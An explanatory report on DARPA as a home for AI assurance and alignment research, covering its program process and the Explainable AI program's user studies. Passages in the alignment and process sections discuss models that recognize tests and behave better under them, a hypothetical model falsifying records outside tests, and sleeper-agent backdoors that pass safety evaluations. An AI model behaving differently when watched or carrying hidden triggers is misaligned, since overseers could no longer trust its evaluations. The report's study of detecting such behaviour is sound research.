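# DARPA as a Home for AI Assurance Research, and Why It Does Not Supply Standing Advice on AI Risk

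## What is DARPA, and why might alignment research be placed there?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the US Department of Defense agency that pays for high-risk technical research aimed at military uses. The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Universities, companies and laboratories do the research in programs that last a few years. Since 2017, some of these programs have worked on explaining, testing and verifying artificial intelligence (AI). In June 2026, DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian funder of basic science, announced AI Forge, a program to understand and control advanced AI and defend it against attack. Policy institutes, some alignment researchers and the White House have all proposed DARPA as a funder for this kind of work.

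The agency began as a response to Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union put into orbit in October 1957. Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy created the Advanced Research Projects Agency on February 7, 1958. Its first assignments were space, missile defense and the detection of nuclear tests, according to *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* (Bonvillian, Van Atta and Windham, 2019). NASA soon took over much of the space work. Computing research that started in the early 1960s led to the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which carried its first signal between two Californian institutions on October 29, 1969 (DARPA, *ARPANET*, 2020). Congress added "Defense" to the agency's name in 1972, and work on stealth aircraft and precision weapons followed. The agency also had bad failures, and at least one was a failure of supervision. Project AGILE, a classified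 program for the war in Vietnam, ran for about a decade while the agency's directors knew little about what it was doing.

DARPA runs no laboratories, and its program managers contract the research to outside teams. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) put its staff at a little over 200 government employees, including about 100 program managers, who usually stay three to five years. DARPA now has six technical offices: Biological Technologies, Defense Sciences, Information Processing Techniques, Multi X, Strategic Technology and Tactical Technology. Its director reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who is also the Department's chief technology officer. The current under secretary, Emil Michael, has brought DARPA, the Department's AI office and several other innovation bodies into one structure. He told a House subcommittee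 that the purpose was to get new technology to the troops faster (Michael, *On Science and Technology Posture*, 2026).

According to DARPA, Congress gave it $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the President has requested $5.039 billion for 2027, which would be an increase of about 17%. The 2027 request is only about a third of one percent of the $1,450 billion that the Department of War requested in total for that year, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026).

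The sum looks enormous, though, next to existing funds for alignment. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, a fund backed by several governments, AI companies and philanthropies, has a little over £27 million. But the comparison is misleading, because most of DARPA's money goes to other work. When Michael described the agency's year to Congress, the examples were battlefield medicine, heavy-lifting drones and self-driving ground vehicles. According to Defence Blog's *DARPA aims to develop trustworthy AI for defense purposes*, DARPA official Matt Turek has said that about 70% of the agency's programs use AI, machine learning or autonomy in some way, but a program can use AI without studying whether it is trustworthy.

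### Alignment and AI assurance

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend, including when the system is very capable or nobody is watching it. AI assurance means producing evidence about whether an AI system will behave acceptably in a stated use, through testing, proof, monitoring or explanation. Unlike alignment work, assurance work does not change the system, and its evidence may show that the system will behave unacceptably.

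A drone whose vision system learned from pictures taken in clear weather might mistake an ambulance for a truck in fog. This is an assurance problem and hardly an alignment problem. The engineers know what they want, the system falls short of it, and the remedies are familiar. They can add foggy pictures to the training data, measure the error rate at different visibilities, and ground the drone when visibility drops below some threshold. A more capable vision system would make fewer of these mistakes.

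A language model might refuse to falsify a maintenance record whenever its input looks like a test, but falsify the record in ordinary use. Its test scores would be accurate, but the buyer would learn almost nothing from them about how the model behaves in use. Running a thousand more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model's behavior depends on whether the situation resembles a test, and testers struggle to remove that resemblance. Greater capability may worsen the problem, because a more capable model can detect subtler signs of a test.

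*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, collects much of the existing evidence for something like this second case. On some evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in September 2025, showed signs of recognizing a possible test more than 80% of the time, compared with under 10% for the model before it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal features associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved more often. The experiment shows that a model's good behavior under test can depend partly on recognizing the test, though it doesn't show that the model had a secret plan.

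The two fields need some of the same tools. Someone certifying the drone and someone studying the language model both want to predict behavior in conditions they have not tested, and both would gain from better interpretability, or methods for working out why a system produced an output or took an action. Some failures also concern both fields. CNAS describes a game-playing agent that learned to reach a coin in levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. This was an alignment failure, because the agent had learned the wrong goal, but an ordinary test with the coin moved was enough to reveal it.

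Defense officials use the word "alignment" in other senses too. The Department's AI office defines it as a measure of how far models represent human preferences or values. In 2022 DARPA started In the Moment, a program that VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* described as an attempt to "align" AI systems with human decision-makers in situations with no agreed right answer. The program's aim is narrower than keeping a very capable system honest when nobody is checking it.

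Loose vocabulary can do harm here. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI developers of replacing established safety methods with vaguer ones of their own, and so lowering the bar for military use. It argues that large general-purpose models should meet the same assurance standards as any other safety-critical equipment. The objection is fair when DARPA funds "alignment", because a model with good goals is still unfit to fly a drone if it cannot see through fog.

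### Research, advice and oversight

An institution that wants to reduce the risks of AI can pay for research, choosing the questions and teams and getting methods and findings in return. It can also give standing advice, meaning continuing advice on risk from a body that outlasts any project and has a recognized route to decision-makers. Or it can exercise oversight, with authority to demand information about a system, review it, and delay or stop its use.

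Sleeper agents show how research, advice and oversight differ. These are models that behave normally until a particular phrase or circumstance sets off harmful behavior, and Anthropic's researchers have deliberately built some that passed standard safety evaluations. Suppose a university team with a federal grant invents a reliable way to find such triggers. That completes the research. Two years later, the Department's leaders still need an adviser to tell them that a model on a classified network has never gone through the new test, and how worried they should be. If the vendor declines to hand over the model, somebody also needs oversight authority, which research can't supply, to insist on access and keep the model off the network in the meantime.

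Defense users need all of this because they are already deploying AI on a large scale. Michael told Congress in May 2026 that GenAI.mil, the Department's platform for commercial language models, drew more than 1.4 million users and 65 million prompts in its first five months. The Department had also just signed agreements with eight companies to bring AI to its Secret and Top Secret networks. At one Army headquarters, nine writers used the platform to write an operations order for an exercise in six weeks. Such orders had previously taken six to nine months and involved hundreds of staff officers. Fewer people now handle the text, so presumably fewer could notice a subtle error.

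The Department's AI strategy of January 2026, which CNAS quotes, accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." That judgment may be defensible, but it depends on how imperfect the alignment is, which is a research question. It also depends on whether the people making the decision learn the answer and whether anyone can reverse the decision.

Proposals for the advisory and supervisory work tend to place it outside DARPA. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, starts from the fact that a handful of companies hold most of the expertise on advanced AI. It calls for the government to get better at spotting risks, changing policy quickly and responding to incidents. It proposes that the lead across agencies be the government's AI testing center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, then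 called CAISI and renamed CAISSI in 2026.

### Who wants DARPA to fund alignment, and why

Nearly all arguments for placing alignment research at DARPA start from the concern that companies will underfund some of it. In a June 2025 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon argued that companies will fix the failures their customers notice, such as a chatbot that gives bad service. They are less likely to pay for slow work on why models develop unexpected abilities, or on what happens when many AI agents interact and nobody is clearly liable for the result.

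In *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*, a Wall Street Journal opinion piece, Rosenblatt and Berg (2025) wrote that "Private labs optimize for commercial performance, which means critical security challenges go unsolved." They compared alignment with cryptography, which the government has long funded for similar reasons. Both work at AE Studio, a company that does alignment research and that by March 2026 was running a small alignment project with DARPA money, so they know the field but also have a stake in its funding.

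DARPA makes the same argument in its list of research challenges for AI Forge. It says the problems of high-stakes military use are "underfunded and under-explored" because they lack an immediate commercial payoff (DARPA, 2026).

AI companies do alignment research of their own, and CNAS points out that they have a commercial motive for it, since distrust could limit what their products are allowed to do. But it says a company racing for market share finds it hard to spare scarce researchers and computing power for problems that may arrive later. Companies therefore probably neglect particular topics rather than the whole field.

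A gap in the market is a reason for public funding, but NSF or CAISSI could also provide it. The arguments for choosing DARPA are thinner. One is its tolerance for risk. Kraprayoon would leave the more fundamental questions to NSF's fast grants and give DARPA and its counterpart in the intelligence agencies the more ambitious programs with national security uses. Another is that DARPA could bring together people who now work separately. Kraprayoon proposed a research consortium, led jointly by DARPA and NSF, in which companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models. In exchange, they would see the results early, share the intellectual property, and have government-funded researchers working on their problems. In *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA's program announcement, manager Matthew Marge made a similar point about research that needs "both massive scale and deep, mission-driven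 work", which neither universities nor companies can easily pursue alone.

Military buyers also have strong reasons to want predictable systems, as the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 argues. The plan, reprinted with comments in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), notes that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. AI Forge resulted from the plan's recommendation for a technology development program on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA with NSF and the testing center as partners.

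The recommendation won support outside government. In *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed DARPA-led research into opaque models, arguing that unpredictability in defense systems is unacceptable. CNAS later named DARPA among the agencies that should fund the alignment topics that companies neglect. Rosenblatt and Berg go further, proposing that the Department write alignment research into its large AI contracts. They cite the DARPA director's stated goal of "military-grade AI".

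The most detailed plan is *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, from the Institute for Progress, a policy institute. It proposes a new AI Security Office, starting with a $250 million pilot in which red teams try to plant hidden triggers in models and blue teams try to prevent them. DARPA's role would be to choose the teams, through a deputy director from the agency. For review, a separate committee of three senior officials would vote on new projects and budget shifts, and the Department's inspector general could send in auditors. The plan also identifies DARPA's distance from Silicon Valley and the leading AI companies as a weakness, and would open an office there to compensate.

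### Six tests for a home

Research, advice and oversight require different things from an institution. A funder can do its job well and still close a program after four years, but an adviser who is gone after four years has mostly failed. Oversight also requires examining the model in use, whereas a research team can learn a good deal from a public one. Six tests show these differences.

- Technical depth: can the institution recognize a good research question, find people able to answer it, and tell a solid result from a weak one?
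- Continuity: do its expertise, its tools and its attention to a risk last longer than one program or one person's appointment?
- Independence: can its people report an unwelcome finding without permission from those who want to field the system?
- Access to real systems: can researchers examine the models, data and working conditions that the military uses, instead of stand-ins?
- A route to decision-makers: does a finding reach, through a recognized channel, an official who can act on it in time?
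- Openness of results: can outsiders read the findings, check them, and reuse the data and code?

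## How does a DARPA program start, run and end?

A DARPA program usually starts when the agency hires a program manager. Applicants send in a résumé and a sketch of a program they would like to run, and they must be US citizens able to hold a security clearance. Those hired receive a two-year appointment that DARPA can extend to four years, according to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*. In Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*, Joshua Elliott, who managed programs from 2017 to 2023, recalled that the biggest part of the interview is a practice pitch. According to DARPA (2024), the information office also looks at how candidates take criticism, because managers do none of the technical work themselves and have to motivate the people who do.

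Older accounts give longer stays, typically three to five years, and Fisher (2021), in *Serving as a DARPA PM*, gave six as the maximum. Both these stays and the shorter current offer fit within the limit set by the statute behind DARPA's special hiring power, which allows four years plus an extension of up to two, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4092*. About a quarter of the managers leave each year, but that figure is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests, because it comes from one office director's estimate in DARPA (2016). Ranka (2019), in *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation*, put turnover nearer a fifth. The two rates imply average stays of four and five years.

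Such constant hiring would be hard under ordinary civil service rules. In 1998 Congress let DARPA appoint outside scientists and engineers directly, without the usual procedures and at higher pay. It made the power permanent in the defense act for fiscal year 2017 and in 2019 raised the number of people DARPA can hire this way from 100 to 140, according to the Congressional Research Service. Universities can also lend DARPA their staff. Kathleen Fisher kept her tenure, and her university kept paying her salary, which DARPA reimbursed. Company employees usually have to resign first and accept much lower pay, according to *Some Questions about the DARPA Model* (Windham, 2019). This makes it harder to recruit alignment experts, many of whom work for companies.

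### From an idea to an approved program

Hiring a manager does not commit the agency to the manager's program. Ranka, who ran programs from 2008 to 2013, said approval can take a few weeks or, in some cases, years. Elliott estimated that nine in ten new managers change or drop their original idea. To test whether an idea is promising, a manager can first pay for a "seedling", a quick study that produces enough evidence to turn disbelief into doubt.

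The manager also prepares answers to a set of questions that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, wrote for judging proposed programs. The official list, DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, has eight, which in condensed form are:

1. What is the goal, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do this now, and where does current practice fall short?
3. What is new here, and why should it work?
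4. Who cares, and what would success change?
5. What are the risks?
6. How much money does it need?
7. When will it be finished?
8. Which "exams", halfway through and at the end, will show whether it has worked?

Someone proposing a program on sleeper agents, which are models with hidden triggers, could answer most of these questions fairly easily. The goal is to find the trigger before anyone deploys the model, and current practice falls short because standard evaluations can miss it. The eighth question is much harder because examiners can grade a detector only on triggers they know about, which in practice means planted ones. Harmful behavior that arose by accident in training may look quite different.

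Misuse does not appear on the list by name. A DARPA manager could raise it when answering the question about risks, but could also answer that question by discussing only technical failure. According to The Learning Agency's *Does The Heilmeier Catechism Need A 2.0?*, Jason Matheny added a question about misuse when he directed IARPA, the intelligence agencies' version of DARPA.

The manager pitches the program for thirty minutes to the Tech Council, which consists of the heads of the technical offices and the agency's leaders, and then takes questions for another thirty. Fisher says the council will want to know why DARPA in particular should do the work. The director and deputy director make the final decision. DARPA leaves it to them because, in its view, committee votes tend to favor whatever nobody objects to.

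This standard account fits some parts of the agency better than others. Cheney and Van Atta (2019), in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, examined nine cases and found no single process. Managers' own ideas mattered most in the offices closest to basic science, while large military systems tended to come from above. CALO, one of DARPA's best-known AI efforts, also came from above. It was a software assistant whose technology later went into Apple's Siri. Tony Tether, then director, rejected the first proposal and insisted on a focus on machine learning. David Gunning, who managed the work from 2003 to 2008, arrived after the bids were in. AI Forge also began with instructions from above, from the White House, and it follows a different procedure.

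### Choosing the teams

After approval, the manager writes a Broad Agency Announcement, a public call that sets out the program's goals, its measures of success and the rules for bidding. Universities, companies and laboratories then compete to become "performers", DARPA's word for the teams it pays. A good proposal takes several people about a month to write. Jackel (2019), in *Program Management at DARPA*, recalled getting five to ten times more proposals than he could fund, and finding it painful to read so much work that he could not fund. Managers later began asking for short white papers first and encouraging only the teams more likely to win to write full proposals.

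DARPA differs most from the National Science Foundation in how it chooses teams. NSF program managers generally inherit their programs, must send proposals to panels of outside experts, and choose mainly by the panels' rankings. DARPA managers may seek peer review but need not, according to the Congressional Research Service. Jackel appointed and led a panel of a handful of government employees, who ranked the proposals. The director then funded the list from the top down until the money ran out. Fisher found it easy to assemble a qualified panel from the national laboratories, the military laboratories and the National Security Agency. Assembling one may be harder for alignment, where government has fewer specialists, although DARPA can also take advice from outside experts.

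Freedom from peer review helps most when the experts are wrong. DARPA tells of an engineer who promised vehicle armor that would improve survival in roadside bombings fivefold. Reviewers called the idea crazy and thought a factor of two was about the limit. DARPA funded it anyway and got a factor of ten. The agency chose that story to illustrate its own good judgment, and it is less likely to publicize the times it overruled the experts and wasted the money. Fisher's program, HACMS, is better evidence because outsiders attacked the result. The $80 million program set out to build software with mathematical proofs that it lacked certain weaknesses, at a time when most experts thought such methods worked only on toy problems. In 2017 professional hackers attacked a Boeing helicopter in flight with two test pilots aboard. They started with full control of one section of its mission computer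 and failed to break out of that section.

The two funders can also work in sequence. NSF paid the Stanford mathematician Gunnar Carlsson for pure research in topology, the study of shape. Benjamin Mann, an NSF official, thought the work might help with large data sets and arranged for a DARPA manager to hear Carlsson speak. DARPA paid for a seedling, which found patterns that existing methods had missed, and Mann moved to DARPA to run a full program. Mann and Carlsson had shared a doctoral adviser, and Mann later became a vice president of the company Carlsson founded based on the results. Cheney and Van Atta cite this as an example of how well managers and researchers know one another. Such close ties help a manager spot a good idea early, but they can also exclude a newcomer whose idea is equally good. The same could easily happen in alignment, which is a small field.

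Putting the chosen teams under contract takes about three more months. Since 1989 Congress has also let DARPA use "other transactions", agreements that need not follow the government's procurement regulations, because some companies with useful technology cannot or will not deal with those regulations. Congress has since extended this power to the rest of the Department. In fiscal year 2020, industry did 62% of DARPA's research by value, universities 18% and foreign organizations about 1%. In 2011 DARPA's Cyber Fast Track program used an existing federal purchasing scheme to hire independent security researchers who had never worked for the government. Small alignment groups would probably need something similar.

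### Milestones, evaluators and early endings

DARPA managers supervise far more closely than most grant officers do. Elliott's programs held meetings of all participants every six months, sometimes with as many as 200 people, along with working-group calls five times a week and day-long visits to individual teams. Managers set milestones in advance and decide whether to keep funding a team based on its progress toward them. Many programs also run in phases. CALO had four, each ending with an evaluation. One of its tests compared the system's performance with and without learning, which showed whether learning, rather than good engineering elsewhere, accounted for the improvement.

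Some programs pay a separate team to do the testing. Elliott's ASIST program tried to build AI that could understand and coach a small group of people. Some performers built the AI agents, others supplied the psychology, and a single team built the virtual test environment, designed the experiments and ran the evaluations. This arrangement stops performers from evaluating their own work, but the evaluators are still not independent of the manager, who selects them and whose program they are grading. Windham notes that DARPA has no separate evaluation or audit office. The manager and the office director judge progress continuously, and the agency's leaders review every program once a year.

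A program can end early if the results disappoint. ALASA, which aimed to launch small satellites from an aircraft, depended on a new propellant that proved dangerously volatile in tests. DARPA stopped developing the launch vehicle at the end of 2015, partly because of the propellant and partly because private companies were lowering launch costs on their own. A failed program need not harm its manager. Both test flights of a hypersonic glider ended after about nine of a planned thirty minutes, but the manager still won DARPA's Program Manager of the Year award for 2011.

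DARPA ends fewer projects early than its reputation suggests. An essay by Benjamin Reinhardt, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why and how does DARPA work?* (2020), put the share at only 10%. Ranka estimated that five or ten programs in a hundred meet their goals and pass to users. These numbers are rough, and projects are not the same as programs, but together they suggest that most of DARPA's work continues to its planned end without achieving what the manager first promised. Much of it presumably still produces something useful.

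### An illustrative timeline

The timeline below illustrates how much of a program its founder runs, using durations that former managers have reported. It allows six months for a manager to win approval for a first program, because Fisher said this takes between one and six months and Jackel spent six months learning the field before he proposed anything. The next four durations are Ranka's, with his 45 to 60 days for proposals rounded up to two months. In this example, the program and the manager's appointment each last four years.

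| Stage (illustration) | Months | Ends in month |
|---|---|---|
| Manager develops an idea and wins approval | 6 | 6 |
| Manager writes the announcement | 1 | 7 |
| Teams write proposals | 2 | 9 |
| Panel reviews and selects | 2 | 11 |
| DARPA and the teams agree contracts | 3 | 14 |
| Research under the first manager | 34 | 48 |
| Research under a successor | 14 | 62 |

The successor runs 14 of the 48 months of research, or about 29%. This assumes nearly eight months between approval and the start of work, which is the sum of the separate stages Ranka gave. His own total for that period was "about six months", which would reduce the successor's share to a quarter.

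How much research a manager hands over to a successor depends mostly on how long the manager stays. A manager who leaves after three years hands over 26 months of research, more than half, and one who leaves after two years hands over 38. Managers also hand over more of a later program than of their first. If the same four-year manager wins approval for a second program at the end of year two, its research starts in month 32 and a successor runs two-thirds of it. Handovers are common but not inevitable. Fisher managed the first half of HACMS, which lasted four and a half years, while Gunning stayed with CALO throughout.

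The new manager decides whether to continue an inherited program and in what form. DARPA regards this as a safeguard, because someone with no attachment to the original idea will cut what isn't working. But a slow line of alignment research could lose its only champion while its results are still ambiguous, and the program will lose some of what the first manager knew.

### What former managers say about success and failure

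Ranka considers a program to have failed if the manager misunderstood the problem, chose poor goals and measures, or overlooked risks that could have been reduced, but not if the manager did all that properly and the problem was too hard. This definition suits research on whether a model hides its intentions, where a well-run program might end without an answer. It would be less reassuring to an official who needs the answer before a deployment.

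Elliott's account is more about timing and people. He had spent $10 million to $12 million over four years on language-processing tools for extracting causes and effects from documents. When large language models arrived, he replaced the tools with a fine-tuned model. On the first attempt, the model worked as well as the tools had, and in some cases much better. His original plan had been reasonable, but he had not foreseen how fast the field would move. He also told Statecraft that he took on too many programs at once and was too slow to learn how much of the job was managing people. He said DARPA had not given much thought to management experience when hiring.

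Jackel warned that flattery can lead a manager to believe in their own brilliance, because people who depend on the manager for money stop contradicting them. The danger is greater where no outside panel has to approve the manager's choices. Fisher put more weight on writing a clear announcement at the start, since teams that misunderstand it will build the wrong thing.

All of this is testimony from people who did well at DARPA and mostly liked it. Cheney and Van Atta point out that the agency publicizes its successes more than its failures, which biases any study of its methods, including theirs. Russell (2023), another former manager, found the standard advice on running such agencies insightful but paradoxical, because they are supposed to stay agile while building continuity, and to drop many ideas early without dropping a good one by mistake.

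### How well the process suits alignment

DARPA's willingness to fund unfashionable work is probably its best qualification as a home for AI assurance research. HACMS would have struggled to win funding from a panel of the experts who thought its methods only worked on toy problems. Some alignment ideas face similar doubts, such as mathematical guarantees about a model's behavior. A program manager who believes in one of these ideas has to convince a few DARPA leaders instead of a whole field.

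A DARPA program can give several teams the same models and the same hidden test, and bring them together twice a year to compare results. If every research group instead tests its method on models it chose itself, nobody can tell which method works better. NSF could also pay for a common test, but its grant officers normally can't make grantees use it.

Speed is a more doubtful advantage. Eight months from approval to the start of research is fast for a government agency but slow compared with AI development. Signs that a Claude model recognized a test became far more common from one release to the next, so a program designed around the earlier model would have started with the wrong problem. But DARPA managers can change course without waiting for a new grant cycle, as Elliott did. DARPA also has faster ways to fund research than a full program, including "explorations", which it designed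 to shorten the time from concept to award.

Milestones are the part of a DARPA program that fits alignment research worst. DARPA wants measurable targets before the work begins, and alignment researchers have no agreed measure of whether a model is honest when nobody is checking. Suppose the sleeper-agent program requires teams to find 90% of planted triggers by month 18. The teams will get good at finding the sort of trigger the evaluators plant. A team that instead studies how deceptive habits arise in ordinary training may do more for safety but lose its funding.

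DARPA has some answers to this. Ranka says that measures can change as a program learns more, and Windham reports that some directors don't hold projects to their original milestones, although others require formal approval for any change. The goal of a first phase could be to develop a good test, with a separate team trying to break each test the performers propose. According to The Learning Agency, Christian Macedonia, another former manager, has suggested letting some programs declare themselves exempt from Heilmeier's questions. That goes too far for alignment, where a program without an exam could spend years on work that nobody can show to be useful. Revisable milestones with outside testers seem better, but they depend on a director who allows revision, and the next director may not.

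DARPA's preference for things it can demonstrate causes a related difficulty. Ranka says that research purely for scientific understanding is not DARPA's mission, and that a program ending in only a paper has not proved what is possible. Some of the most useful alignment results might be papers of that kind, such as a proof that no test of a certain type can detect a deceptive model. DARPA does fund basic research, which rose from 3% of its budget in fiscal year 1996 to 15% in 2021, but one deputy office director told DARPA that the agency still asks what use will come of it. A program manager could reasonably answer that an impossibility proof would stop the Department from relying on a test that cannot work, but would have to make that case to the Tech Council without a prototype to show.

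## What did the Explainable AI program find?

DARPA's Explainable AI program (XAI) ran from 2017 to 2021 and funded machine learning systems that explain their outputs, along with experiments on whether those explanations help users. The researchers tested their explanations on about 12,700 people. In several of these studies, explanations improved people's performance, mainly when the task was hard and the AI was often wrong. People also liked having explanations, but that doesn't show the explanations helped them. Meanwhile, a team mostly at Google showed that some popular explanation methods produce convincing pictures that barely depend on the model being explained.

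David Gunning, who had managed CALO a decade earlier, created the program. By 2015 neural networks were beating older AI methods but were much harder to understand. DARPA spent a year consulting researchers before it issued a call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), and work began in May 2017. Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, the best inside account of the program's first half, describes the intended user as someone who depends on a system's decisions, such as an intelligence analyst or a drone operator. An explanation should help that person judge where the system is strong or weak and predict what it will do in a new situation.

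DARPA expected a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The most accurate methods, such as deep neural networks, seemed the hardest to explain, while easily explained ones, such as decision trees, were less accurate. The agency therefore wanted a range of methods, so that a future buyer could choose how much accuracy to give up for explainability.

### The teams and the evaluator

Eleven teams built explainable systems for two kinds of military problem. In data analytics, an algorithm searches video and other material and flags items for an analyst, who must weed out the false alarms. In autonomy, an operator reviews a drone's or robot's past missions and decides which future ones to trust it with. Five teams worked only on analytics, three only on autonomy and three on both.

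A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. It began with a long literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), and then drew up a model of what a good explanation should do. In this model, an explanation improves the user's understanding of how the system works. That improves their performance on the task, and they learn when to trust the system. Each step gives researchers something to measure. DARPA had also hoped for a computational version of the model, but that proved too ambitious.

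The Naval Research Laboratory was the program's evaluator. It was originally supposed to set common problems in the second phase so that DARPA could compare the teams directly, but the program's leaders decided they would learn more from a variety of problems. The laboratory instead scored the design of each team's user study, including the task, the choice of participants and the analysis. This probably improved the experiments, but without a common test it was hard to tell which method worked best.

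XAI also changed managers, which is normal at DARPA. Gunning left in 2019, about halfway through the program, and Matt Turek managed the rest.

### What the user sees

Many of the teams used saliency maps, heat maps laid over an image to show which parts mattered most to the model's answer. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which XAI partly funded, presented a way to make these maps without access to the inside of the model. The method hides random parts of an image, records the model's score each time, and works out which parts tend to be visible when the score is high.

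In symbols, *I* is the image and *M* is a mask that equals 1 where a pixel stays visible and 0 where it doesn't. The model's score for the masked image is f(I ⊙ M). The importance of a pixel λ is the average score over all the masks that leave it visible:

S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

There are far too many possible masks to try them all, so Petsiuk and colleagues sampled 4,000 or 8,000, depending on the network.

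One of their examples is a photograph of several sheep in which a standard image classifier also detected a cow. A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows how the method finds the reason. The picture is divided into three patches: a white sheep, a black sheep and some grass. The model's "cow" score is 0.6 whenever the black sheep is visible and 0.1 otherwise. Each patch is visible in four of the eight possible masks, and the method averages the score over those four. The black sheep's average is 0.6. The white sheep and the grass each average 0.35, because the black sheep is visible in only two of their four masks. The user sees a red glow over the black sheep and can guess that the training data included too few black sheep.

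Oregon State University's team explained an agent that played a simple strategy game. An agent of this type learns by trial and error to predict the total future reward of each possible move, and it picks the move with the highest total. A single number tells a user very little, so Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, trained the agent to make a separate prediction for each of six types of reward and then add them up. The user sees the predictions as bars. With invented numbers and only three of the types, a choice between two targets might look like this:

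| Predicted future reward | Attack target A | Attack target B |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging enemy forts | +70 | +40 |
| Destroying enemy forts | +60 | +20 |
| Damaging friendly forts | −50 | −5 |
| Total | +80 | +55 |

The agent attacks A, and the bars show that it does so despite predicting much greater harm to its own side. A commander might well disagree with that choice. The bars also accurately reflect how the agent decides, which a heat map may not, because the agent chooses by adding up these numbers. But they don't explain why it predicts −50.

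Charles River Analytics, a company working with two universities, ran experiments on the AI agent itself. Its software changed one feature of a game at a time, such as the number of enemies, and recorded whether the agent acted differently. It used the results of many such changes to build a causal model of the agent's choices. A user could click on any move in a replay and read which conditions had led to it.

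### When explanations helped

The clearest positive result came from a guessing game at SRI International, a research institute. Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Explain That?*, showed players five similar photographs, one of which the computer had picked as the secret picture. Players asked questions about it, and an AI answered, often wrongly. Some players also got heat maps, some got the AI's answers to five related questions, and some got both. The related answers could reveal that the AI was contradicting itself.

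Sixty-nine online workers played 1,469 games. They won 61% of games without explanations and 71% of games with the related questions. With heat maps alone they won 67%, a gain too small to rule out chance. Explanations helped most when the AI's answers were mostly wrong, because a few sound explanations let players notice the problem and ask a different question. But explanations that independent raters judged wrong could badly hurt performance, probably because they led players to reject correct answers.

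At Oregon State, Anderson and colleagues showed 14 of their agent's decisions to 124 people with no training in AI. One group saw heat maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. Everyone then described how the agent worked. Only the group with both kinds of explanation did significantly better than the group with neither. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed a real flaw in the agent, which predicted heavy penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy.

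But describing an agent is easier than predicting what it will do. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) report in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* that success at guessing the agent's next move varied widely from one decision to the next in every group, and nobody seemed to improve with practice. This is disappointing, because an operator deciding whether to send a drone on a new mission needs to predict its behavior more than describe it.

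The team then tried a different agent, one that planned by searching through possible futures, and let people inspect its search. In a small study of 22 students, those who could see the search made 48 comments about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 from those who could not. Next, the researchers gave users a procedure based on the US Army's after-action review, in which participants compare what should have happened with what did happen and work out why. Users predicted the agent's behavior, watched it, and then studied the explanation. They found significantly more of the agent's reasoning flaws than people who had the same explanations without the procedure, and a larger share of the flaws they reported were real.

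Charles River's final study used *StarCraft 2*, a commercial strategy game. Players could hand half their troops to an AI helper that the researchers had sabotaged so that it failed in about a third of the rounds. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reported that explanations improved players' understanding and scores, and that there was no significant improvement without them. One helper stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who worked this out lured enemies away from that corner.

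This is impressive, but the researchers had planted the faults themselves and could state each one in a sentence, which may not be possible with accidental faults. The players were also surprisingly reluctant to give up wrong ideas. Some understood correct explanations but rejected them because they thought no human would fail that way. Others said the helper was scared of big enemies when it was just attacking whatever was nearest.

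### When they raised trust or made no difference

*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation by Turek, summarizes what DARPA learned from the user studies. Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for people to need them, and they help most when the AI is wrong or the case is unusual. Reading them takes effort, which can cancel the benefit. Users prefer AI with explanations to AI without them. In work on self-driving cars at the University of California, Berkeley, letting people give the car advice raised their trust more than explanations alone did. The presentation gives no effect sizes for any of these findings.

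Preference and trust are weak evidence of usefulness. In an earlier version of SRI's game, about 60 people competing in teams could buy explanations with points. They bought them in 61% of games in the first half of the contest and 91% in the second. They won 47% of the games in which they bought explanations and 28% of the others, but they chose when to buy, so the explanations may not have been the cause. If a heat map makes a soldier trust a system more without helping the soldier spot its mistakes, the soldier is worse off than before. DARPA knew this, and the program's stated goal was "appropriate" trust, which includes knowing when not to trust a system.

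A study of radiologists shows that people can understand a system well without doing the job well. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare showed doctors well-chosen examples of what an algorithm had learned, to explain its diagnoses of collapsed lungs. According to Turek, the doctors could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. That would help someone testing the algorithm, but it is less obvious how it would help a patient.

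Results outside the program have been just as mixed. Researchers working with the financial company Feedzai gave fraud analysts explanations from three popular methods, but the analysts' decisions were no better than when they saw only the model's prediction, according to AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023). Unlike most participants in the XAI studies, the analysts were professionals working with real transactions. About 10,800 of XAI's 12,700 participants took part unsupervised, many through online labor markets, and soldiers under pressure may not behave as they did.

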